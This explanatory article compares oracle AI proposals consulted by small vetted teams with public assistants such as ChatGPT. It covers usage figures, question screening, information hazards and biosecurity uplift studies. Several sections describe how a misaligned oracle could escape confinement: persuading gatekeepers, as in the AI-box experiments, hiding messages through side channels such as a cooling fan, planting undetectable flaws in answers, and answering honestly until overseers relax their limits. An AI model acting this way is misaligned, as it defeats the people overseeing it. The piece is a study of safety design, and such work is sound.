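# AI assistants open to everyone compared with oracles consulted by vetted operators

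## From an oracle for a few to an assistant for everyone

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence that acts in the world only by answering questions. The idea comes from the literature on how people might keep control of a machine far more intelligent than themselves. *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the idea at length, and fairly sceptically, in *Thinking inside the box*. They feared that a superintelligent system would have great power to direct the future and might use it to pursue goals that its makers had got wrong. Solving that problem in general had turned out harder than people expected, and making a machine safe if it only answered questions looked like a smaller problem, though still a considerable one. They concluded that an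 oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI while remaining potentially dangerous.

Part of *Thinking inside the box* covers how to confine an oracle physically (called boxing), which questions are safe to ask, and what to do if the oracle uses its answers to manipulate readers. An operator is a person whom those in charge of an oracle allow to question it. Such proposals generally assume only a handful of operators, partly because the oracle might manipulate anyone who reads its answers. Later designs restricted the answers further. In one, the oracle chooses its answer as if nobody would ever read it; in another, the answer can carry only a small amount of information.

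Companies went on to build question-answering systems for the public instead of for a few vetted operators. These systems, called assistants, are language models (programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to write replies to text). Examples include ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, and Anthropic's Claude. The company that runs an assistant is its provider. Unlike an operator, who puts questions to an oracle, a provider keeps the system running so that strangers can ask it questions.

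Question restriction is any arrangement that decides which questions get an answer, and for whom. For an oracle, a few people make these decisions using their judgement. The provider of a public assistant has to rely on rules and software. The rules are in a usage policy, the provider's written statement of what people may use the model for. The software includes the model itself, which the provider trains to give refusals, replies that decline all or part of a request. Many providers add classifiers, separate models that score questions or answers and can block them. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer what its safeguards should refuse. Even without a jailbreak, safeguards sometimes stop a legitimate request (a false block) or let a harmful one through (a miss).

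Assistants now also act through tools. The "dots" that OpenAI extended to more ChatGPT subscribers in December 2026 run on their own virtual computer and can book restaurants, order groceries or watch a website for changes, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). The comparison with an oracle concerns only assistants' older function of answering questions.

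### The two arrangements side by side

The oracle described in the proposals differs from ChatGPT, the most widely used public assistant, in almost every aspect of how people interact with it.

| | Oracle consulted by operators | Assistant open to the public (ChatGPT) |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | A small team, vetted in advance | Anyone in a country where the service runs; about 1.2 billion people a week in September 2026 |
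| How many questions | Few enough for people to weigh one at a time | About 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025 |
| Who screens them | The operators and their overseers, before the machine receives anything | Software, in nearly every case: the model's own refusals and the classifiers around it |
| What form answers take | Narrow by design, such as a number or a choice from a short list | Free text, code, images, speech |
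| Who reads them | The operators | The asker, and anyone the asker passes them to |
| What those in charge know of the asker | Name, record and reason for asking | An account and its history at most; less when the asker has not logged in |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the assistant. The assistant column describes a real service with all its faults, while the oracle column describes a hypothetical arrangement whose operators behave as the designers would like. A real team might have leaked answers, let in colleagues, or asked more and bigger questions once the answers proved useful.

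The machines also differ. The 2012 paper is about a superintelligence, and the main danger it considers comes from the machine's goals. Much of what a provider guards against today comes from users. A small team of operators could therefore matter for more than one reason, and a substitute for it might serve only some of them.

### How many people, how many messages

The count of 1.2 billion weekly users comes from OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, dated 29 September 2026. Its wording ("our collective 1.2B weekly users") leaves some doubt about whether the number covers ChatGPT alone. RTTNews reported that by December the company was giving the same number for ChatGPT specifically, along with more than 100 million paying subscribers.

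ChatGPT's growth has been fast, even for consumer software. It had about 700 million weekly users in mid-2025. OpenAI (2025) reported more than 800 million at its developer conference that autumn, and the company reported more than 900 million in early 2026. In *The Work Now Within Reach*, published on 8 September 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), reported more than one billion users across the company's products.

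ChatGPT's growth was steepest in the last stretch. Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product, said that it had gained roughly 100 million weekly users in each of two successive 30-day periods, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. That is more than three million people a day. To vet them as the owners of an oracle would vet an operator, an organisation would have to clear nearly forty new users every second, not counting existing users.

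Message counts are scarcer than user counts. The latest daily total from OpenAI dates from mid-2025, when the company told the news site Axios that ChatGPT was handling over 2.5 billion prompts a day. Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT's daily prompt count* noted that the figure had been one billion in December 2024.

Research from the same months supports this. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by OpenAI's economists and the Harvard economist David Deming, found that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. The United Nations University's digest of the study, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, converts the daily total to about 29,000 messages a second.

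These numbers deserve some caution because they all come from OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in large ones, and because the study had not been peer reviewed when UNU wrote its digest. The study also leaves out business and education accounts, users under 18 and people who use ChatGPT without logging in. If the daily total leaves out the same groups, the true figure for 2025 was higher.

The number of messages sent per day in late 2026 can only be extrapolated. In mid-2025 the average weekly user sent between three and four messages a day. At the same rate, 1.2 billion users would send about 4.3 billion a day. Friar reports that people on individual plans send roughly 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month, which would raise the total as users settle in, but a user base with 200 million recent arrivals would lower the average. Fry's claim that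 ChatGPT handles about one search-like query for every five of Google's does not resolve this uncertainty, since OpenAI did not say which Google figure it used, or for what period or region.

Human screeners could not come close to handling even the older figure. A reviewer who takes one minute to read a message and decide whether the model should answer it, and who works eight hours without a break, gets through 480 messages a day. The traffic of mid-2025 would have needed about 5.2 million such reviewers on duty every day of the week. Together, they would also need to read many languages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic are the most common of these languages, while Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have made the largest percentage gains in their share of users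 since July 2023.

### What people ask for

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the company's own account of the 2025 study, sorts messages by what the sender wants. It classes 49% as "Asking", meaning requests for information or advice. These messages are the most similar to an operator's consultation of an oracle, and on the mid-2025 total they come to about 1.2 billion a day. Another 40% are "Doing", where the user wants the model to produce something, such as a draft, a plan or a piece of code. The remaining 11% are "Expressing", which includes personal reflection and play.

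The "Doing" share matters for the form of the answers. A designer who limits an oracle to a number or a short list of options also limits what anyone can do with the output. A public assistant produces finished work. Its users also create 1.5 billion images a week, and 250 million of them use its voice features weekly, according to Fry's figures in The Free Press Journal. A public assistant has given up whatever safety an oracle would gain from restricted answers, because people use it mostly for the richness of its answers.

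People mostly use assistants for everyday matters. Chatterji and colleagues found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing account for nearly 80% of conversations, and that more than 70% of use is unrelated to work. According to UNU's digest, tutoring makes up about a tenth of all messages. The public asks for help with homework and letters to the landlord, whereas an operator with access to a superintelligence would presumably save it for questions that justified the trouble and the risk. Anyone who screens the public's requests is therefore looking for a rare harmful one among an enormous number of ordinary ones, and every rule that catches the harmful request is also applied to the rest.

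### What the provider knows of the asker

Those in charge of an oracle would know each operator personally, or at least have a file on them. The way OpenAI compiles its statistics gives some idea of how much less an assistant's provider knows about its users. OpenAI does not collect users' gender, so it estimates gender from their names and drops the names it cannot classify. It infers users' language from their messages. To learn what people use ChatGPT for, it runs a classifier on messages from a sample of 0.1% of users whose accounts fall within a set period, assigning each message to one of 53 categories. It also excludes users under 18, but only those it can identify.

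The 2025 study, the largest published on what people ask an AI system, used automated tools to label 1.5 million conversations. OpenAI stresses that the researchers read none of the messages, and the study reported results only for groups of at least 100 users. There are good privacy reasons for these limits, and few people would want them lifted.

Those rules are for research, and a provider can examine an individual account more closely when it has cause. The same statistics exclude "banned users", so OpenAI evidently does assess some individuals. But it starts with little information about most users. Just over 100 million of its 1.2 billion users subscribe, so about one in twelve leaves billing details. Most of the others have given only what they chose to type into a sign-up form, and some use the service without logging in.

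Better identification would help only partly, because knowing who someone is does not reveal why they are asking. A toxicologist, a crime novelist and a poisoner can all send the provider the same sentence about the same compound. A supervisor in the oracle scheme could ask the operator in person why they wanted to know. An assistant can ask too, but it cannot check the answer.

The small team was supposed to assess each question before the machine received it, and to keep the answer among people someone had reason to trust. Can anything do both jobs when more than a billion strangers are asking the questions?

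## Why oracle proposals assumed a small, trusted team

Most of the reasoning for a small team comes from *Thinking inside the box*. A superintelligence with the wrong goals may give an answer that sounds sensible but is a trap, so Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed rules for what operators ask, how they choose their questions, and how they use the answers.

### Rules for asking

Operators should ask narrow, specific questions. A question about how to end poverty lets the oracle choose the means, the timescale and which side effects to mention, while a question about whether a particular alloy will crack at a particular temperature leaves it almost nothing to choose. Operators should also avoid long undirected conversations, which give the machine many chances to steer a person, with each of the person's replies showing it how well the steering works. In a companion paper, *Risks and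 mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), Armstrong added that any question gives the oracle information about the people who ask it, and that they cannot know how much.

The team would publish its questions in advance and vote on each one, asking it only if nine-tenths were in favour, so two doubters in a group of ten could stop a question. Operators would also attach a caveat telling the oracle not to answer if the answer would be disruptive. The caveat could help if the oracle was obedient and its operators had not foreseen the effects of an answer, but it offers no protection against a deceptive oracle because the oracle itself does the screening.

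The team would prefer answers that people could check, with effects that they could reverse if an answer turned out to be wrong. It would also limit how much the oracle could say. Armstrong's example in the companion paper is an oracle that can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined".

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed a stricter protocol in *Leakproofing the singularity* (2012). It allows only "safe questions", which a person could answer without the machine's help, given enough time. Suppose a scientist has two candidate cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to develop and test, and no reason to favour either. If one of them works, the scientist will eventually find it without the oracle. The oracle says only which to try first. Its answer is a single bit (one choice between two equally likely options) and saves a year and a half on average. A group of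 experts would review each question before anyone asked it, and simple programs with no power to release the AI would handle all contact with it.

People would mostly want a superintelligence to answer questions they could not answer themselves, so a team that kept to Yampolskiy's rule would be under constant pressure to relax it.

Drafting a question, publishing it, having experts review it and voting on it takes up days of several people's time, so these procedures keep the number of questions low whatever the size of the team. "Small" can therefore mean few people or few questions, and "trusted" is a separate requirement. Which of these a designer needs depends on the danger they want to prevent.

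### Fewer people to manipulate

*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017), a paper mainly about mathematical oracles, notes that an oracle can influence the world only through its user. The fear that it would manipulate that user rests on three premises: the oracle has goals its makers did not intend, it can predict how a reader will react to an answer, and some reader can do something that serves those goals, such as connecting it to a network.

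Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals in order to decide how to think: what knowledge to gather, how to distil it, and which possible response to pick. He was responding to the common objection that answering a question does not seem to involve wanting anything. Katja Grace quotes his reply in *Superintelligence 15*, her notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky concluded that a powerful optimiser with different values from ours is frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions".

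His evidence on the second premise came from role-play. In the AI-box experiments, Yudkowsky played a confined AI and communicated by text with a gatekeeper, played by another person, who could let the AI out but would receive $10 for keeping it in. According to Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Yudkowsky talked his way out in three of five attempts. Armstrong argued that a superintelligence should do much better than a human.

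Five games are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If they were independent trials with one underlying rate, it could lie anywhere between about 15% and 95%. The gatekeepers also had only $10 at stake, and people guarding a real superintelligence might be more stubborn. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) mention the experiments only in a footnote to *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, where they describe them as informal and the success rate as surprisingly high. Still, the games show that argument alone can sometimes persuade someone who has agreed in advance not to be persuaded, and the case for a small team requires little more evidence than this.

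Suppose that an oracle has a 1% chance of persuading any one person to release it, independently of the others, and that any one of them can do so. The chance that at least one person gives in is about 5% with five people, 63% with a hundred, and nearly 100% with a thousand. This is the simplest argument for a small team. The risk of release depends on how many people are able to release the oracle. A thousand readers with no access to the machine could not do so, though the oracle might still persuade them to do other things.

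Good character protects an operator less than one might expect. Armstrong wrote that "genuine altruism is no defence", because an oracle could offer a kind person a world without poverty, war or disease. An operator needs to be hard to persuade, and vetting for decency does not test for that. Requiring several people to agree before anyone changes the oracle's confinement would help more, provided the oracle could not persuade them one at a time.

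One later design, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call the counterfactual oracle, does without the small team, at least as a defence against manipulation. With some small probability, an event called an erasure hides the oracle's answer from everybody. An automatic system then waits to see what happens, scores the answer for accuracy and rewards the oracle accordingly. If no erasure occurs, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. Because it earns nothing when people read its answer, an oracle built to maximise this reward gains nothing from manipulating its readers, however many there are.

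The design works only for questions that the automatic system can score without interference, and its answers describe what would happen if nobody read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies whose investors and customers reacted to the forecasts. A company that would have made 6 with no forecast made 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero when the forecast was erased unread, but not when people saw it. A few operators who kept a forecast to themselves would disturb the market much less, which is some reason to limit the audience even for an oracle that has no motive to deceive.

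### Counting what an oracle can say

Throttling also addresses manipulation, but by limiting what the oracle can say. Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers that its designers know or strongly suspect to be safe. If the designers want more general answers, they can instead estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm and allow only shorter ones.

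Bits give a rough measure of how much a fixed list of answers restricts an oracle. An answer chosen from three options carries at most log₂(3), or about 1.58 bits, so a team that asks 50 such questions receives at most about 79 bits. That still allows some 7 × 10²³ possible sequences of answers, so an oracle could in principle pass on a very short coded message.

A single 300-word answer in ordinary English carries about 1,800 bits, assuming six characters per word, counting the space, and one bit per character. One bit per character is a common rough estimate, and it is low because readers can guess most letters from those that come before them. The answer carries nearly 23 times as much information as the whole series of 50 three-way answers, and matching it would take more than 1,100 such answers. If the oracle could write any string of letters and spaces, including nonsense, the limit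 would be about 4.75 bits per character, or some 8,600 bits in all, but operators would presumably notice nonsense.

Armstrong also considers an intermediate format, in which the oracle gives the first three significant figures of a probability. These carry nearly 10 bits of information, about six times as much as a three-way answer, though he points out that the team might then need fewer follow-up questions.

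The total matters because answers that are harmless individually can be dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine designers who are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but whose question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If nobody can verify the first half until the second arrives, each oracle can deliver half of a harmful message. If each question had three possible answers, the fourth answer would bring the total above 5 bits.

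Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to check each answer, give the reward and end the episode before asking the next question. The oracle's reward must also depend only on its next output, so that it has no incentive to work towards a goal over many questions. Resetting the machine after each question serves a similar purpose.

Throttling depends on keeping questions few and answers short, not on how many people ask. Fifty questions from one operator and one question each from fifty operators give the same 79 bits if somebody eventually combines the answers. A trusted team helps only by keeping to those limits.

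Counting the bits in an oracle's official answers misses two risks. The oracle may also send information through other channels. Yampolskiy, in *The AI containment problem*, gives the example of an AI that controls its processor's cooling fan and uses it to send Morse code. The second risk is that a short answer may have larger consequences than a long one. Armstrong warned that even an oracle restricted to three answers could push human development in a particular direction through what it approves and rejects.

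### Less dangerous knowledge to leak

An oracle might also do harm by telling the truth, even without hidden goals or clever persuasion. This argument assumes that some true answers would help people do great damage, that the oracle could find them before anyone else, and that someone outside the team would use them if they leaked. Bostrom calls such dangers information hazards and has sorted them into types.

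Trustworthy operators matter most, because one careless or malicious person with one dangerous answer is enough to cause harm. Keeping the team small also helps, since each extra person who knows a secret might reveal it. Limiting the number of questions helps much less, because the danger depends on what the team asks. A team could ask a thousand questions about bridge design without creating a hazard.

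Limiting an oracle to short answers protects less against misuse than against manipulation, because an asker who already has most of a plan needs very little from the oracle to complete it. In Yampolskiy's example, a cancer researcher uses a single bit to decide which of two treatments to develop first. If two weapon designs took as long to test as those treatments, a single bit would save a weapon-maker the same year and a half.

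The rule about publishing questions in advance lets outsiders object before the oracle receives them, but it also reveals which problems a team with a superintelligence thinks are worth solving, and perhaps which ones it has decided are too dangerous to pursue. Keeping the questions confidential would hide this information but prevent public scrutiny. A team could reasonably compromise by publishing most of its questions and having a separate group review the rest in private.

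### Time to check every answer

A team that cannot trust an oracle might still be able to trust answers that are hard to find but easy to check. A mathematical proof, for example, may take years to discover and an afternoon to verify, and the verifier need not care about the prover's aims. According to the online reading notes *From Superinelligence* [sic], Bostrom counted this among the ways an untrustworthy oracle could still be useful.

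*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* warns that an oracle could give answers that are difficult to verify and use them to carry out intricate plans without the user's knowledge. Armstrong gives the example of a brilliant piece of technology with an undetectable "poison pill" inside. Engineers would have to understand every part of such a design to check it, which could take longer than inventing a worse one themselves.

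The case for going slowly therefore assumes that bad answers are possible, that competent people can detect them, and that detecting them takes much longer than asking. This is a reason to limit the number of questions but not the number of people, since more checkers would allow more questions. The checkers need expertise and honesty about their results, but they do not all need access to the oracle.

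To save time, Armstrong proposed that the team ask only questions people could solve themselves given long enough, let the oracle answer them all, and then thoroughly test a random selection. He suggested that a thousand tested answers would give a good estimate of the oracle's reliability, however many questions the team had asked. The team has to choose the sample after the answers arrive, because an oracle that could tell which questions were tests might answer those differently.

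Checking a random sample of a thousand answers is a sound way to estimate the average error rate. If all of them are correct, the team can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all the answers are wrong. A team with only 50 answers doesn't need to sample, because it can check them all. But for a service that gives 2.5 billion answers a day, an error rate just under 0.3% would still mean more than seven million wrong answers daily. Sampling is also far worse at detecting a rare, deliberate lie than frequent errors. If an oracle planned one decisive lie among a million honest answers, the lie would have a 99.9% chance of being left out of the sample.

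Armstrong also suggested putting the same question to several different oracles that cannot communicate with one another. A lie would succeed only if they all told the same one, which is unlikely if they differ enough and do not know each other's goals. This could help people check answers they cannot verify themselves. But oracles built by similar methods might make the same mistakes, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seemed.

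### Who gains the power

*Superintelligence 15* records Bostrom's observation that people could misuse an oracle even if it had no hidden aims and gave only true answers. The reading notes add that he thought an oracle might give its operator a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, and that it offered only limited protection against an operator's foolishness.

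Armstrong argued for oracles on the grounds that libertarians, communists and religious groups would disagree completely about what values to build into an AI that acted independently, but could all agree on a safe oracle, which stays in its box and answers accurately. As he put it, the difference between Hitler and Gandhi is not relevant to whether an oracle is safe. That makes an oracle much easier to specify. But a safe oracle would also serve Hitler as accurately as it would Gandhi, so the designers have to rely on the choice of operators for all the values they left out of the machine.

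The argument for trusted operators assumes that good answers bring power, that the oracle serves whoever is asking, and that rivals do not have an equally good one. The same assumptions are also reasons against having very few operators. A team of three could turn the oracle from a public resource into a means of private power if all three made bad decisions, or if one member dominated the others. According to Grace's notes, Bostrom hesitated to rank oracles as safer than other kinds of AI, partly because of the danger of depending on a single human.

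The nine-tenths vote and the published list of questions make more sense against this background. Without shrinking the team, they make it harder for one person or a small faction to use the oracle for private ends. For the same reason, the voters should probably come from groups with different interests, even if that slows agreement. The dispute over whether to concentrate such power in trusted hands or spread it more widely has since extended to public assistants.

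### The team as the weak point

*Thinking inside the box*, by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, identifies the people around the oracle as a weak point, even with a small team. Operators make mistakes, work under time pressure and are tempted by power. The physical defences in Armstrong's companion paper include a metal cage, a concrete bunker and explosives around the machine. He thought the effects of these defences were well understood, but the behaviour of a group of frightened experts is understood much less well.

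A team in a hurry could abandon most of the rules. Grace pointed out that close oversight might cost too much for heavily supervised AIs to compete with more independent ones, especially if its main purpose was to prevent unlikely disasters. A team might spend two years publishing questions, voting on them and checking answers without incident, then see a rival drop these steps and move faster. Its record would make each extra question or slightly longer answer look safe. An oracle with bad intentions could give correct answers until the team relaxed the limits itself, without having to persuade anyone to open the box.

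Voting helps only if the voters' failures are independent. A commenter on Grace's notes compared the problem to a nuclear launch that requires several people to act together, and asked how anyone could know that all the key-holders were honest. The commenter also worried that a capable AI could divide the key-holders and win them over separately. Armstrong expected an oracle to exploit rivalries, institutional weaknesses and moral dilemmas better than any human could.

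Yampolskiy tried to reduce the human role by having unintelligent programs deal with the machine, but people still have to write those programs and experts still have to decide which questions are safe. He thought long-term confinement was unlikely and hoped his protocol would give researchers a little more time. Armstrong defended boxing in similarly modest terms, arguing that an imperfect precaution is better than none and that a good box would at least leave the oracle with no way out except through people.

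Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom said that choosing the operators and designing institutions to keep them careful were beyond the scope of their paper. That left open who would appoint the operators, who could dismiss them, and who would have the authority to stop a question that nine-tenths of them wanted to ask.

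## Information hazards when anyone can ask

An oracle's owners would vet its operators partly to keep dangerous truths among people who would not misuse them, whereas a public assistant answers whoever asks. How much this difference matters depends on the kind of truth. The usual terms for classifying such truths come from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

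A data hazard is detailed information that could be used to cause harm, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear bomb or, on a smaller scale, the code to a neighbour's burglar alarm. An idea hazard is a general idea that can lead to harm even without the details. The idea that nuclear fission could power a bomb was enough to set capable physicists to work. After August 1945, every government also knew that such a bomb worked, which made it more likely that others would try to copy it.

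An attention hazard arises when someone points out which of many known facts matter. A person who wants to do damage has many methods to choose from, so a hint about the most promising few saves a long search, even if every fact involved is in a library. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A template hazard comes from an example that people copy, sometimes unintentionally, such as a bad role model.

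Some of these hazards are harder to screen for than others. A classifier can learn to recognise blueprints because they resemble one another, but an attention hazard may consist only of the order in which an answer lists its options. Refusals also reveal information. Bostrom warns that an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable, and anyone with an account can find out what a public assistant refuses to discuss.

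### What the size of the audience changes

Some knowledge is dangerous because everybody can get it, and weapons methods are the clearest case. Suppose one person in ten million would use such a method if they had it. An unvetted team of ten operators would have about a one-in-a-million chance of including such a person, but ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would include about 120. The proportion is made up because nobody knows the real one, but for any given proportion, the expected number of misusers grows with the audience.

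Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who fears that if enough malicious people have an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". It also quotes David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks and says bioterrorism is so rare because most people don't want to do it and those who do rarely have the expertise. A public assistant could give that expertise to people who want to carry out an attack.

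A blueprint leaked from a small team could reach the same billion people as an open assistant, but they would have only the blueprint. An assistant can also explain it, adapt it and answer questions about it.

Other knowledge is dangerous because only a few people have it. Bostrom's mildest example is the job applicant who loses to a rival who knew more. At the other extreme, an oracle might give its operators a decisive advantage, such as a way to read every other government's messages. The public assistant is safer in this respect because an answer that anyone can get gives nobody an exclusive lead, although a government with laboratories and money can do more with the answer than a student can.

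The benefit of open access shrinks if the provider keeps a stronger model for itself, because its staff then have privileged access, as an oracle's vetted operators do. Bostrom notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and he quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz as saying that for many insiders, access to classified information is the main source of their power. A provider that withholds an answer to keep it from terrorists therefore also makes that answer more valuable to anyone who still has it.

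Some facts are dangerous only for a time. A flaw in widely used software is useful to attackers from the day someone finds it until most users have installed a patch. If an oracle found one, its operators could tell the software's maker and keep quiet until the patch was released. Their silence would help only until someone else found the flaw.

The maker of a program and an attacker can both ask a public assistant to find its flaws, and their requests may look identical to the provider. The maker has a head start if it asks before releasing the software. After release, the attacker needs only one flaw, while the maker has to find and repair as many as it can and then persuade users to update. This is one reason some providers reserve their strongest cyber models for verified users. Permanent refusal would be too restrictive, because an explanation of a flaw becomes useful for teaching once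 people have repaired it. A small team could follow a repair and decide when to explain the flaw, but a classifier with fixed categories would not take into account that the danger had passed.

The questions people ask can also be hazardous information. Bostrom asks how useful it would have been for a twenty-first-century Stalin to search his citizens' emails and search-engine queries, including those written before he came to power. An oracle's question list would expose the priorities of one small team, while a public assistant's records contain the worries, plans and symptoms of a large part of the world's population. A provider that keeps more of these records to catch misuse makes the hazard worse.

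### The argument that it is already public

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI than with the other sources available to them. Researchers often express it as a ratio. If 10% of people complete a task using the internet and 15% complete it when they also have an AI, the uplift is 1.5. The other sources include other AI models, so the uplift from one provider's model falls whenever a competing model would answer the same question. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes how Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about preparing clinical samples and several open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, then answered it.

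In April 2026, biosecurity experts who test chatbots told the New York Times that several had given them detailed help with biological weapons. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the outputs reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Spelled out, the argument from public availability goes like this:

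1. Every dangerous fact in the answer is already in public sources.
2. Anyone who wants those facts can find them without the AI.
3. So the answer does not increase what the asker can do.
4. An answer that does not increase what the asker can do causes no harm, so the provider may as well give it.

Step 1 is mostly true of individual facts. Bostrom pointed out in 2011 that the genomes of several extremely dangerous pathogens were in the public domain, and Transformer's article accepts that a language model cannot run experiments to discover new facts. But an assistant tailors its answers to the asker. A library can hold every general fact needed to explain why one person's experiment failed without holding the explanation itself.

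Step 2 is weaker, because facts scattered over hundreds of papers, some of them wrong or out of date, are of little use to someone who doesn't know which papers to read. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, told Transformer that there was a "pretty stark qualitative difference" between typing a question to get all the information synthesised and searching, probably unsuccessfully, for the pieces. An assistant can also supply facts that the asker would not have looked for. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist and one of the testers in the New York Times report, said one chatbot "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". This is also a problem for question restriction, because screening a question does not reveal what additional information the answer will contain.

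Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured how much this help improves accuracy in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 biology novices difficult problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information. The groups were small and everyone knew which condition they were in, but these limitations are unlikely to explain such a large effect. If finding public facts were as easy as claimed in step 2, the internet group's accuracy should have been much closer to that of the group with language models.

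Step 3 also fails to account for mistakes. An assistant can try to identify which step a user got wrong, which a textbook cannot do. The Virology Capabilities Test measures this kind of help with 322 troubleshooting questions. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, novices with language models scored 28%, and the latest models on their own scored between 55% and 61%. Zhang and colleagues report that the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison between experts and novices favors the novices. The gap between the novices and the models on their own is more informative, because it shows that the novices did not use much of the help available.

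A sceptic can defend step 3 without relying on steps 1 and 2 by arguing that the main obstacle is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. If a lack of practical skill stops most people, even perfect instructions add little. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a deadly agent is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping.

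Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio reply in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or in weeks without it. Learning to carry out a whole procedure in order and on time takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They think the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills. They argue that these skills are common, citing the 7,500 students who compete each year in iGEM, a contest in engineering biological systems. Most of these students presumably have teachers, teammates and a working laboratory, which a lone attacker would lack.

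Step 4 requires step 3 to be true of every asker, not only on average. An answer's average effect could be close to zero even if it were decisive for a few people, and a public assistant is open to them too.

### A trial at the laboratory bench

The best evidence about hands-on work is a randomised trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In summer 2025 they recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience in the Boston area. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions, safety training and a short course on using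 language models, but no instruction in the laboratory work itself. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio was 0.79, but with so few successes the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

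Other measures tended to favour the AI group. It had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more of its members got that far. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated an uplift of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the models helped at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so its result is suggestive rather than confirmed.

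The cell-culture figures also bear on the dispute about tacit knowledge. The researchers had expected the task to be hard, because a mentor usually teaches sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells. But more than half of the internet group managed it, which supports the claim that beginners can pick up basic skills alone. The very low success rate over the whole sequence, though, supports the sceptics.

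*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That seems fair for the models and users tested. The trial was much less able to detect a moderate effect. Its planners assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

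The participants also differed from determined attackers. Their work was easier because they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not need to acquire materials or combine the tasks into one project. But they could study only during sessions, for at most 156 hours, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Because they were there to attempt the tasks, the trial could not show whether an assistant makes more people try. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

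### Whether newer models would do better

Before the trial, benchmark scores had suggested that novices might gain a great deal. In a post published by METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, one of the trial's authors recalls that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The models may have helped less than expected in the lab because participants lacked manual skill, or because the models gave them bad advice. Joe Torres, an author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

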